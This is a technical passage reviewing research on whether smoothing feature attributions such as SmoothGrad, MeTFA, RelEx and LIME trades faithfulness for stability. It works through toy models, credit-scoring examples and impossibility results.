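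Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, about 0.71, but as written it needs C₁ below 1/4. The denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is zero at C₁ = 1/4 and negative above it, and infidelity is never negative. The mistake is easy to fix by keeping a term that the proof drops. The denominator then becomes (1 − √C₁)², which works for any C₁ below 1.

The bound can be informative, as the one-line model shows for a perturbation that lowers x by 1 and smoothing with σ = 0.05. The output falls by close to 1 wherever the perturbation starts, so C₁ is about 0.00008. The raw gradients predict falls between −4 and 6, but their errors mostly cancel, so C₂ is about 0.005. Their average infidelity is 12.6. With these values, the theorem limits the smoothed gradient's infidelity to 0.062. Its actual infidelity at x = 0 is 0.060, compared with 25.3 for the raw gradient.

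If the perturbation lowers x by only 0.01, C₁ is close to 1. At this scale the raw gradients are nearly correct, and they differ because the model behaves differently at different points on the ripple. The bound then guarantees nothing useful, even with the repaired denominator. At x = 0, smoothing raises the squared error from 0.000004 to 0.002.

The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing will help at every input, because it compares the smoothed explanation's infidelity at x with the original explanation's average infidelity nearby. Yeh and colleagues say that this average is usually very close to the original explanation's infidelity at x itself, but the two can differ widely in the one-line model. At x = 0.031, halfway down the ripple, the raw gradient is 1, which is nearly perfect for a step of 1, yet the average infidelity around that point is 12.6.

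### An example with two features

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which smoothing corrects an explanation that leaves out a feature. The model has two features, a and b. Suppose a is the larger, and let n be a − b rounded down to a whole number. The output is

- a − n/2 if n is even
- b + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd.

The function is continuous, but its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the gap between a and b changes. At (20, 11.9) the gap is 8.1, so n is 8, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the gap is 7.9, so n is 7, the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The input and output have hardly changed, but all the credit has moved from a to b.

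The raw gradient at (20, 11.9) implies that b has no effect, but raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. SmoothGrad with a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which correctly predicts the rise of 2. It is also far more stable than the raw gradient, since it hardly changes between nearby inputs.

The smoothed attribution works well because the output is always between (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 0.5. As in the one-line model, the output follows a simple trend with small deviations, and the smoothed attribution describes the trend. It is less accurate than the raw gradient for very small changes. Raising b from 11.9 to 11.95 doesn't change the output, as the raw gradient predicts, but the smoothed attribution predicts a rise of 0.025.

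### Results on image classifiers in 2019

Real networks may not be a simple trend plus a small ripple, so Yeh and colleagues also tested smoothing on three image datasets. They averaged explanations over 200 copies of each image, changing every pixel value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.2. They estimated max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation among 50 random neighbours, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. They reported averages over 50 images.

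Every explanation was rescaled before scoring, to length 1 in the sensitivity test, so smoothing couldn't improve a score just by shrinking the explanation. The comparison is also between explanations of the same model, which avoids the problem of comparing infidelity between models with different outputs.

The table gives each result before and after smoothing. In the "local" row, the attributions are scores per unit of change in a pixel, and the perturbation replaces the whole image with a noisy blank one. In the other rows, Yeh and colleagues multiplied these scores by the pixel values and perturbed the image by removing square patches.

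| Dataset | Raw gradient, max-sensitivity | Raw gradient, infidelity | Integrated gradients, max-sensitivity | Integrated gradients, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | 0.86 to 0.23 | 4.12 to 1.84 | 0.77 to 0.22 | 2.75 to 1.52 |
| MNIST | 0.56 to 0.28 | 2.38 to 1.89 | 0.47 to 0.26 | 1.88 to 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.15 | 15.99 to 13.94 | 1.08 to 0.90 | 16.03 to 15.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 to 0.59 | 0.25 to 0.24 | 0.93 to 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.23 |

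Yeh and colleagues compared the max-sensitivity and infidelity of explanations with and without SmoothGrad. Smoothing improved 22 of the 24 comparisons and worsened none. The raw gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15, and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet stayed at 0.15. Yeh and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they write that SmoothGrad improved both measures for every explanation on every dataset.

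Stability mostly improved a lot, except on CIFAR-10. Two unrelated explanations of length 1 differ by about 1.41, so a value of 1.15 means that a small change in the image could still alter the explanation a lot. Faithfulness improved substantially only for the local explanations on MNIST. Infidelity on ImageNet fell by about 4%, and Yeh and colleagues give no margins of error for their 50 images. The safest conclusion is that smoothing made explanations on ImageNet much more stable without a measurable loss of faithfulness.

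In the local MNIST test, the most faithful explanation was the attribution designed to minimise infidelity, which scored 0.51 compared with 1.84 for the smoothed gradient. But it was less stable than the smoothed gradient, with a max-sensitivity of 0.35 compared with 0.23. An explanation that is both unstable and unfaithful can still improve in both respects.

Smoothing also improved explanations less when the model was already smoother. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, smoothing lowered the raw gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.13 but its infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35.

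The 50 random neighbours probably missed the worst changes. Wang and colleagues searched for these using attacks like those of Ghorbani and colleagues. They attacked 500 images from CIFAR-10, 500 from a dataset of flowers and 1,000 from ImageNet. On most measures, SmoothGrad and a version of it with uniform noise withstood the attacks better than the raw gradient and integrated gradients.

### Infidelity falls, then rises

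Yeh and colleagues also varied the smoothing radius for local gradients on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, max-sensitivity fell, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

The one-line model behaves the same way, and the constants in the theorem suggest why. As the radius grows, the average includes more gradients with errors in different directions, so more of the errors cancel and C₂ falls. But the average also includes more inputs where the model really behaves differently, so C₁ rises. Once most of the errors have cancelled, further smoothing mainly adds information about inputs other than the one being explained.

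The best radius therefore depends on the model and on the perturbations in the faithfulness test. A radius of 0.2 worked for Yeh and colleagues' tests on MNIST, but it may not work for a different test. Someone who wants both stability and faithfulness could plot this curve for their own model, using perturbations that match the changes they care about, and choose the radius with the lowest infidelity.

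### Using a median instead of an average

A few extreme values can distort an average. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which is less affected by them. It applies any attribution method to several noisy copies of the input, then sorts each feature's scores. It calculates a range that should contain the median score with 95% confidence and averages only the scores inside that range. With the default of ten copies, this drops the lowest score and the two highest.

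MeTFA can also test whether a feature's median score is above or below a threshold. It labels each feature as significantly important, significantly unimportant or undecided, so a user can see which parts of an explanation are too noisy to rely on.

Gan and colleagues measured stability as the standard deviation of the scores when they added random noise to the input, averaged over 100 images and three kinds of noise. With normally distributed smoothing noise, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation on one network from 0.036 to 0.016 for the raw gradient and from 0.177 to 0.079 for LIME. On another network, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.116 to 0.050 for RISE, which hides random parts of an image and gives more credit to the parts that were visible when the output was high.

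MeTFA helped less when the original explanation was already stable. For ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.040 to 0.033 on average. When the only noise was a change in brightness, the standard deviation rose from 0.011 to 0.020, probably because each run of MeTFA uses fresh random copies, which add some variation of their own.

On the raw gradient, MeTFA's standard deviation was about 5% lower than SmoothGrad's with ten noisy copies and 10% to 11% lower with 70. Most of the gain in stability therefore comes from using many noisy copies rather than from replacing their average with a median.

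The median also no longer corresponds to the slope of a blurred model. Suppose a feature's slope is 0 at 60% of the noisy copies and 10 at the other 40%. The average slope of 4 roughly describes how the output changes across the neighbourhood, but the median is 0, which suggests that the feature doesn't matter. Ignoring extreme values helps if they are errors, but not if the model really responds sharply in part of the neighbourhood.

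Gan and colleagues tested faithfulness with insertion and deletion curves, which depend only on the ranking of the pixels. Their overall score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. They also calculated "robust" versions, which use the same explanation but insert and delete pixels in noisy copies of the image. The table shows the overall scores before and after MeTFA for 1,000 images. IGOS searches for a small set of pixels that the prediction depends on.

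| Method | Original image | Copies with uniform noise | Copies with normally distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 to 0.433 | 0.412 to 0.569 | 0.539 to 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 to 0.374 | 0.312 to 0.396 | 0.378 to 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 to 0.277 | 0.236 to 0.334 | 0.251 to 0.281 |

On the original images, MeTFA made ScoreCAM and RISE slightly less faithful and IGOS more faithful. On the noisy copies, it improved all three. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original explanations pick up features that affect the prediction for one exact image but not for slightly different ones. This is consistent with the results for the one-line model, where a smoothed explanation describes a neighbourhood better than it describes a single point.

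The largest gains in the table are less trustworthy than the others. Gan and colleagues divide each curve by the model's score for the complete noisy image. With normally distributed noise, the average insertion result after MeTFA was 1.29 for ScoreCAM and 1.30 for RISE, so partly restored images often scored higher than complete ones. If noise reduces the score for a complete image to nearly zero, dividing by it gives a very large number, and a few such images can dominate the average.

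These tests don't show whether MeTFA makes the raw gradient more faithful. Gan and colleagues left the raw gradient out because they consider insertion and deletion unsuitable for gradient-based explanations.

On text, MeTFA improved both stability and faithfulness, even without noise in the faithfulness tests. Gan and colleagues used a toxic-comment classifier and applied MeTFA to LEMNA, an explanation method that, like LIME, relies on random samples. To make noisy copies, they gave each word a 50% chance of being replaced with a synonym. MeTFA lowered the standard deviation from 0.153 to 0.055, while a plain average lowered it to 0.067. Deleting the top-ranked words reduced the model's score more than it did without MeTFA, and keeping only those words preserved more of the score.

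Part of this improvement may come from using more samples rather than from smoothing over similar texts. MeTFA runs LEMNA ten times, so it uses ten times as many samples, and that alone should make such a method more stable and more faithful. Running plain LEMNA with the same total number of samples would separate the two effects.

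## What stronger smoothing costs

Smoothing works well on the one-line model because the ripple averages out to a trend, but a kink has no such trend. Take f(x) = max(0, x), the output of a single ReLU unit, and suppose x is how far an applicant's income lies above a lender's threshold. Each extra unit of income adds one unit to the credit score above the threshold and nothing below it.

For an applicant at x = 0.1, the raw gradient is 1. SmoothGrad gives 0.84 with σ = 0.1 and 0.54 with σ = 1, because the smoothed slope is the share of noisy copies that land above the threshold. The raw gradient gives the exact effect of any rise in this applicant's income and of any fall of up to 0.1. The smoothed attributions understate the effect of all these changes, by almost half when σ = 1.

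Smoothing also makes different applicants look alike. At x = −0.1 the raw gradient is 0, since a small raise would not change the score. With σ = 1, the applicants on either side of the threshold get attributions of 0.54 and 0.46. These attributions are stable, but they don't show that income currently matters for one applicant and not for the other.

How much smoothing changes the slope depends on whether the noise reaches the kink. At x = 0.3 with σ = 0.1, it rarely does, and the smoothed slope is 0.999 instead of 1. A ReLU network has many kinks at different distances from an input, so it is hard to work out in advance how much smoothing will change its gradient.

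### A proof for SmoothGrad

Tan and Tian say they are the first to introduce a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness in explanations, and they prove that it exists for SmoothGrad. They prove that composing a model with a kernel (a set of weights for averaging over a neighbourhood) makes the explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four backbones (the main networks being explained).

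For any model with some curvature, smoothing can make explanations more stable but less faithful, though whether this trade-off appears depends on the test of faithfulness. The claim that the argument holds for any model is too broad if it means that smoothing reduces faithfulness for every model or on every test. The gradient of f(x) = 3x is 3 everywhere, so averaging it changes neither the explanation's stability nor its faithfulness. And when a test of infidelity uses Gaussian perturbations of width σ, SmoothGrad with the same σ is at least as faithful as the raw gradient for any model.

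### Two networks, two maps

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, a 2025 conference paper, Ye and Farnia study a different kind of stability, namely how much a saliency map changes if the network learns from different examples drawn from the same source. This matters to scientists who use networks to learn about the world, such as those who have used saliency maps to find the region of a retinal photograph related to anaemia. If the map depends on which patients happened to be in the training data, it is a poor guide to the disease.

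They measure faithfulness, which they call fidelity, by the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient, so any departure from the raw gradient is by definition a loss of faithfulness.

They prove a bound for each property. For a network with m input features,

fidelity error ≤ Λσ√m

where Λ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the network's weights. The proof limits how fast the gradient can change and multiplies this by the average length of the noise, which is at most σ√m. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so √m is 388.

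The upper bound on the fidelity error grows in proportion to σ, but the error itself may not, contrary to what Ye and Farnia conclude. For f(x) = x², the raw gradient is 2x, and its average over noisy copies is also 2x, so the fidelity error is zero for every σ. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a network has ten layers whose weight matrices each have norm 2. The gradient's norm is at most 1,024, so the smoothed and raw gradients can't differ by more than 2,048. But Λ is about a million, and with 150,528 features the bound exceeds 2,048 even when σ is 0.000006.

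The proof also assumes an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, which rules out ReLU. Just above x = 0, the raw gradient of max(0, x) is 1, but the smoothed gradient is close to 0.5 even if σ is tiny, so no bound proportional to σ can hold for the gap between them. The ResNets in the paper's main experiments use ReLU, so the proof does not cover them.

For stability, their bound on SmoothGrad shrinks as σ grows, in proportion to

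σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change, and c sets the size of the training steps. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem gives that rate only when βc is close to zero. If βc is 9, doubling σ lowers the bound by 7%.

Neither bound establishes a trade-off, since an upper bound can rise or fall without the actual quantity moving in the same direction, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. Ye and Farnia split a training set into two disjoint parts and trained one network on each, using ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each test image, they measured the distance between the two networks' maps and the distance from each smoothed map to its own raw gradient. As σ increased, the two networks' maps consistently moved closer together and further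 from the raw gradients.

In the experiments, smoothing brings the two maps closer together and moves them further from the raw gradient. Part of this could be shrinkage. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and two short vectors are close together whatever they highlight. If smoothing only halved every score, the distance between the two maps would halve and their distance from the raw gradient would grow.

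Their other comparisons are more informative because shrinking a map's values doesn't change which pixels rank highest. They took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each of two maps and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. They also computed SSIM, which measures how similar two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives average results for 512 ImageNet images before and after smoothing with σ at 15% of the range of pixel values.

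| Networks compared | Method | SSIM | Overlap of top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | Raw gradient | 0.163 to 0.227 | 0.061 to 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | Integrated gradients | 0.270 to 0.326 | 0.085 to 0.163 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 to 0.846 | 0.110 to 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 to 0.140 | 0.025 to 0.068 |
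| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.201 to 0.201 | 0.047 to 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated gradients | 0.268 to 0.242 | 0.053 to 0.121 |

Smoothing makes the maps more stable, but they still differ widely. For the raw gradient on two ResNet-50s, an overlap of 0.122 means that the maps share roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from 57. More smoothing doesn't always help. Ye and Farnia found that, on these measures, the stabilising effect was greatest at a suitable choice of σ.

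They recommend choosing σ according to the purpose of the map. Someone debugging a misclassified image needs to know what this network did, including its quirks, and should smooth only a little. Someone looking for a general pattern in the data can smooth more, because the quirks of one network are a distraction.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat a smoothed explanation as the raw gradient of a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that stands in for the original. SmoothGrad's surrogate is the blurred model. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model f and the surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

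gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Like the fidelity error, this is zero for the raw gradient by definition.

Most explanation methods don't provide their surrogate in a usable form, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the maps. They break each map into coarse and fine patterns and calculate its average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainy maps than for blurry ones. Their estimate is the difference in average frequency between the method's map and the raw gradient.

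The small convolutional networks in the table classify ImageNette photographs, and one uses softplus in place of ReLU. Each value is an average over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of the raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap, SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
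| Gap, integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap, guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Gap, Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM had the largest gap on three of the four networks, and SmoothGrad had the largest on the small ReLU network. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27% on that network but by only about 2% on the softplus network, whose raw gradient was already less grainy than SmoothGrad's map for the ReLU network. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore suggest building smoother networks instead of smoothing their explanations. This avoids the gap but doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

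A large gap shows that a method has changed the fine detail of the map, but the gap can be small even when the map has changed a lot, because the estimate ignores where the patterns are. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. But if a method shifted the whole map so that the highlighted area moved from a truck to the background, the estimated gap would still be zero. Reversing the sign of every score would also leave the map's frequencies unchanged.

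Guided backpropagation differs from the raw gradient only in how it handles ReLU units. The softplus network and the vision transformer have no ReLU units, so the method returns the raw gradient for them, which explains some of the zeros in the table. Distance from the raw gradient is an odd standard for Grad-CAM, because that method marks regions and isn't meant to estimate the effect of each pixel.

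The study also measures graininess within one map, which is different from stability across inputs. A method that returned the same fine checkerboard for every image would be perfectly stable but very grainy. SmoothGrad makes maps both less grainy and more stable, because averaging over noisy copies of the input removes fine detail and much of the variation between the maps of neighbouring inputs.

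### What is known about transformers and language models

These experiments only partly cover transformers. Ye and Farnia include Swin-T, a vision transformer, in their comparisons between networks, where smoothing roughly doubled or tripled the overlap of the top pixels, but they measure fidelity on ResNets. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the gap on ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, but not how much its maps change between similar inputs or between networks. So there is evidence that smoothing improves stability on one transformer and that the gap is small on another, but neither study measures both on the same transformer.

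The low gap for SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16 could mean either that smoothing reduces faithfulness only slightly there or that it has little effect at all. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared versions of the transformer with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth activation function, and concluded that the architecture contributed more than the activation function to the small differences between methods.

It would be risky to apply any of these numbers to language models. Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels, because a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph. For text, the noise has to go into the word vectors, and a noisy vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. A smoothing width of 15% therefore doesn't match any obvious change a writer could make. Replacing words with synonyms, as Gan and colleagues did for a toxic-comment classifier, produces real texts close to the original, but the results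 for Gaussian smoothing don't apply to that method.

### A trade-off in the size of the map

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without using a smoothing width. Its method, RelEx, learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask keeps some pixels and darkens others. RelEx searches for one mask that keeps the network confident in a chosen class across a batch of noisy copies of the image, and it penalises the sum of the mask's values, ‖m‖₁. Another term favours masks whose removed pixels contain little evidence for the class.

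Write L(x, m) for the network's classification loss on the masked image. Lim and colleagues assume that near x this loss is approximately quadratic:

L(x + γ, m) ≈ L(x, m) + ∇L(x, m)ᵀγ + ½ γᵀHγ

where γ is a small change to the image and H is the Hessian of the loss. Suppose the network classifies the masked image correctly as long as the loss stays below some threshold, and let s be the threshold minus L(x, m), which is the room to spare. They show that the image can move by at least

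2s / (‖m‖₁ × D + 2‖∇L(x, m)‖)

before the classification fails, where D is the change in the loss gradient over that distance. If everything else stays the same, a mask with a smaller total works over a larger neighbourhood.

Lim and colleagues then argue that accuracy increases with ‖m‖₁, so greater robustness means lower accuracy. The inequality they cite doesn't support this. It gives an upper limit on the loss, and that limit rises with ‖m‖₁, which if anything favours small masks again. The trade-off still exists, but it comes from s. A mask of zeros turns every image black, so changes in the input have no effect. But a black image contains no evidence for the class, so the loss is high and leaves no margin. Shrinking the mask helps until it removes pixels that the network needs.

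Their experiments don't trace this trade-off. They altered thousands of ImageNet photographs so that a ResNet-50 misclassified them, explained the altered images with several methods, and tested each explanation's accuracy by checking whether masking the image restored its original class. RelEx succeeded almost every time. On a score that combines keeping the important pixels with removing them, it got 0.94 for the weakest attack, compared with 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.07 for integrated gradients. However, RelEx was only about as stable as the other methods, since its maps were no more similar before and after the attack than theirs.

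The test of accuracy is also questionable. Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 images of one class and used RelEx to explain each of the ten possible classes in turn. The resulting masks brought the network's score close to 1 for all ten. They take this as evidence that RelEx can extract whatever evidence an image contains for any class. But the result may only show that a mask with a free value for every pixel can push a network towards any answer, as an adversarial attack does. If so, a high score for the masked image is weak evidence of why the network classified the original image as it did.

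### How wide LIME should look

LIME also has a smoothing width, the kernel width, which sets how quickly an altered copy's weight falls with its distance from x. A narrow kernel bases the linear fit on the closest copies, while a wide one also counts copies quite different from x.

As the kink would suggest, *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that wider kernels make the explanations more stable across repeated runs on average, but the linear model then fits the original model less well. It measures the fit with R², the share of the variation in the original model's output that the linear model accounts for. The user sets the lowest acceptable R², and the program finds the widest kernel that achieves it.

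For max(0, x) at x = 0.1, with Gaussian weights and unlimited samples, R² falls from 0.995 at a width of 0.05 to 0.94 at 0.1 and 0.76 at 1. A user who asked for an R² of at least 0.9 would get a width of about 0.14 and an attribution of about 0.76.

On the one-line model, this rule can lead to a very different explanation from the one the user had in mind. At x = 0, R² is 0.99 for a width of 0.01, where the fit follows the ripple and has a slope of 5.4. It drops to 0.43 at a width of 0.05, then climbs to 0.995 at a width of 1, where the slope is 1. Requesting an R² of 0.9 would therefore lead to the widest kernel available, which gives an excellent fit, but to a different set of inputs. R² at each width measures faithfulness over a neighbourhood of that width, so values at different widths are not directly comparable.

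Wide kernels are also more stable because they let LIME use more of its data, which has nothing to do with the model. Most of LIME's altered copies are far from x. If an image has 20 patches and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, only about one copy in 5,000 hides two patches or fewer. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the copies almost no weight, which leaves little data to fit. LIME's usual penalty on large coefficients can then outweigh the data.

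*GLIME* (2023) addresses this by drawing the copies from close to x, instead of drawing them from everywhere and discounting the distant ones. One of its versions needs far fewer samples than LIME to produce stable explanations. This removes part of the apparent trade-off, because better sampling can stabilise an explanation that changes between runs when a narrow kernel has too little data, without widening the neighbourhood. If the model itself changes across the neighbourhood, better sampling will only describe that change more precisely.

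The right width remains unsettled. *Green LIME* (2025) advises a small width when the model's decision surface is highly non-linear, but adds that choosing a sensible width is difficult or impossible when the surface is unknown. Even when the surface is known, as in the one-line model, the advice suits only someone who wants to know about small changes to the input.

### Why some studies find a gain and others a loss

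Subhash and colleagues cite work in which averaging over a region drastically reduced faithfulness, and a theorem by Yeh and colleagues in which smoothing improves it. They conclude that more robust explanations need not be less faithful. The amount of smoothing explains part of the disagreement. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that infidelity fell at first and rose only once the smoothing radius became large.

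But the amount of smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and Farnia found that fidelity got worse with every increase in σ, starting from none. The main difference is in the test. Suppose infidelity uses Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation τ in every feature. Expanding the square in its definition shows that, for any attribution Φ,

infidelity of Φ = lowest possible infidelity + τ² × ‖Φ − ∇f_τ(x)‖²

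where ∇f_τ(x) is the gradient smoothed with width τ. The best attribution is the one smoothed to match the perturbations, and any other loses in proportion to its squared distance from that one. As τ approaches zero, the best attribution approaches the raw gradient, so the distance that Ye and Farnia measure reflects infidelity under extremely small perturbations.

The kink at x = 0.1 illustrates how one explanation can pass and fail at once.

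| Smoothing width σ | Attribution | Distance from raw gradient | Infidelity, τ = 0.01 | Infidelity, τ = 0.1 | Infidelity, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 1.00 | 0 | about 0 | 0.00075 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.0000025 | 0.00050 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.000021 | 0.0014 | 0.21 |

Smoothing with σ = 0.1 moves the attribution away from the raw gradient, but it also lowers infidelity by a third for perturbations of 0.1. Smoothing with σ = 1 gives the lowest infidelity of the three attributions for perturbations of 1, but the highest for perturbations of 0.1.

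This explains much of the conflict in the literature. In the MNIST experiment on local gradients, Yeh and colleagues replaced the whole image with a noisy blank one. That is a very large perturbation, so a fair amount of smoothing helped, as expected. The results of Gan and colleagues also depended on the test. Faithfulness was slightly lower for some methods on the original images and higher on noisy copies. But the formula applies only to Gaussian perturbations. It doesn't predict the results of deletion tests, which depend on how the pixels are ranked and what replaces them.

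### Fidelity at a point or over a neighbourhood

One way to reconcile these results is to treat the conflict as one between faithfulness at a point and faithfulness over a neighbourhood, rather than between faithfulness and stability. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the distribution of perturbations among five choices that define an attribution method. In their account, this distribution determines which neighbourhood counts as local, and LIME, occlusion and RISE all depend on it. SmoothGrad users make the same kind of choice when they set σ.

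This view fits the evidence well for moderate smoothing. As long as σ is no larger than the changes the user cares about, the smoothed gradient is less accurate for tiny changes but, in the examples above, more accurate for larger ones. At x = 0.1, the raw gradient is better for an applicant whose income might change by 0.01, while the heavily smoothed gradient is better for one whose income might change by 1 in either direction.

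The same view overstates the benefits of strong smoothing. If the relevant changes are about 0.1, an attribution smoothed with σ = 1 improves on the raw gradient only in stability. It is less faithful both at the point and over the neighbourhood, where its infidelity is nearly twice as high.

Stability and faithfulness still conflict when the neighbourhood is fixed. For perturbations of 0.1, the most faithful attributions for the applicants at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 are 0.84 and 0.16. These are closer together than the raw gradients of 1 and 0, but they still differ a lot for two people whose credit scores differ by only 0.1. Making the two explanations more alike would make at least one of them less faithful over the neighbourhood the user chose.

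## Cases in which no attribution can be both stable and faithful

The two loan applicants on either side of the threshold had faithful attributions of 0.84 and 0.16, and moving those numbers closer together made at least one of them wrong. The same argument applies to any model and any attribution method, and gives a minimum error.

Write g(x) for the faithful answer at x, by whatever test of faithfulness the user has chosen, and Φ(x) for the attribution. Suppose Φ changes by at most L per unit of distance. One way to get from g(x) to g(y) is to go through Φ(x) and Φ(y), and the direct route is never longer:

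‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − Φ(x)‖ + ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ + ‖Φ(y) − g(y)‖

The middle term on the right is at most L‖x − y‖, so

error at x + error at y ≥ ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ − L‖x − y‖

If the right-hand side is positive, at least one of the two attributions is wrong by half of it or more.

For example, suppose a lender scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, so f = max(x₁, x₂). If the faithful attribution is the raw gradient, it is (1, 0) when the first income is higher and (0, 1) when the second is. These vectors are 1.41 apart. If two couples are 0.1 apart on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂, an attribution with Lipschitz constant L = 5 can change by at most 0.5 between them. Its errors on the two couples therefore add up to at least 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91, so one of them is about 0.46 or more.

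A larger L can't bring the worst error below 0.71, because we can choose the two couples as close to the line as we like, and L‖x − y‖ then approaches zero. An attribution of (0.5, 0.5) for every couple already achieves 0.71, so no attribution with a finite L has a lower worst error on this model than this constant attribution.

The conflict between stability and faithfulness is less severe for smooth models. The gradient of f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) never changes by more than 250 per unit of distance, so an attribution allowed to change that fast (L = 250) can equal the gradient everywhere. If L = 50, the attribution can change by only about 3.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.063, while the gradient falls from 6 to −4, so the attribution must be off by at least 3.4 at one of those points.

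### Another definition of contribution removes the conflict

The bound depends on g, and the lender's model allows other choices of g. Suppose one couple has incomes (1, 0.9), another has (0.9, 1), and the baseline is zero for both features.

| Method | Attribution at (1, 0.9) | Attribution at (0.9, 1) | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Shapley values | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.14 |

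Both methods give scores that add up to the output, which is 1 for each couple. The higher income determines the output at every point on the straight path from zero, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives the income of 1 a credit of 0.55, the average of 1 if it is added first and the remaining 0.1 if it is added second.

The inputs are 0.14 apart, and so are their Shapley attributions. For positive incomes, the attribution changes by at most about 1.15 per unit of distance between inputs. Someone who takes the Shapley value as the faithful answer can therefore have perfect faithfulness and good stability on this model.

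The scores can mislead people who also want to know the effect of small changes. At (1, 0.9), the second income's score of 0.45 amounts to 0.5 per unit. At that rate, a rise of 0.05 would add 0.025 to the output, but it would actually add nothing.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete (the scores add up to the model's output) and linear (the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions), such as integrated gradients and SHAP. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, someone who uses such a method to infer the model's behaviour can do no better than random guessing. The theorem concerns faithfulness alone, so this limit applies whether or not the attributions are stable.

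A proof that stability and faithfulness conflict therefore has to specify what the attribution is for.

### Explanations that tell people what to change

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies attributions meant to provide recourse, which means helping a person change a decision, such as a rejected application.

In their set-up, a person can move their input by a distance of at most δ and wants a gain of at least τ. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a reachable input that gives enough gain, whenever there is one:

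Φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some reachable y with enough gain

This requirement is lenient, since the attribution can point in any helpful direction, its length doesn't matter, and it can be anything for people whom no reachable change would help. The stability requirement is lenient too, since Φ only has to be continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and there is no limit on how fast it can change.

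They prove that for any δ above zero and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem assumes that

- the gain depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change
- some change of output gives enough gain where staying put does not
- the inputs include a straight stretch longer than δ along which people can move.

The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people can change x by at most 1 and want to raise the output by 0.5. Increasing x works if x is at least −0.25, and decreasing it works if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only decreasing x works, and positive above 0.25, where only increasing it works. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction from it, even though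 either direction would reach the target.

For this model, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both give 2x, which is continuous and equals the slope, so stability and faithfulness do not conflict under the gradient test. This attribution fails only as advice about how to change x, and only at x = 0.

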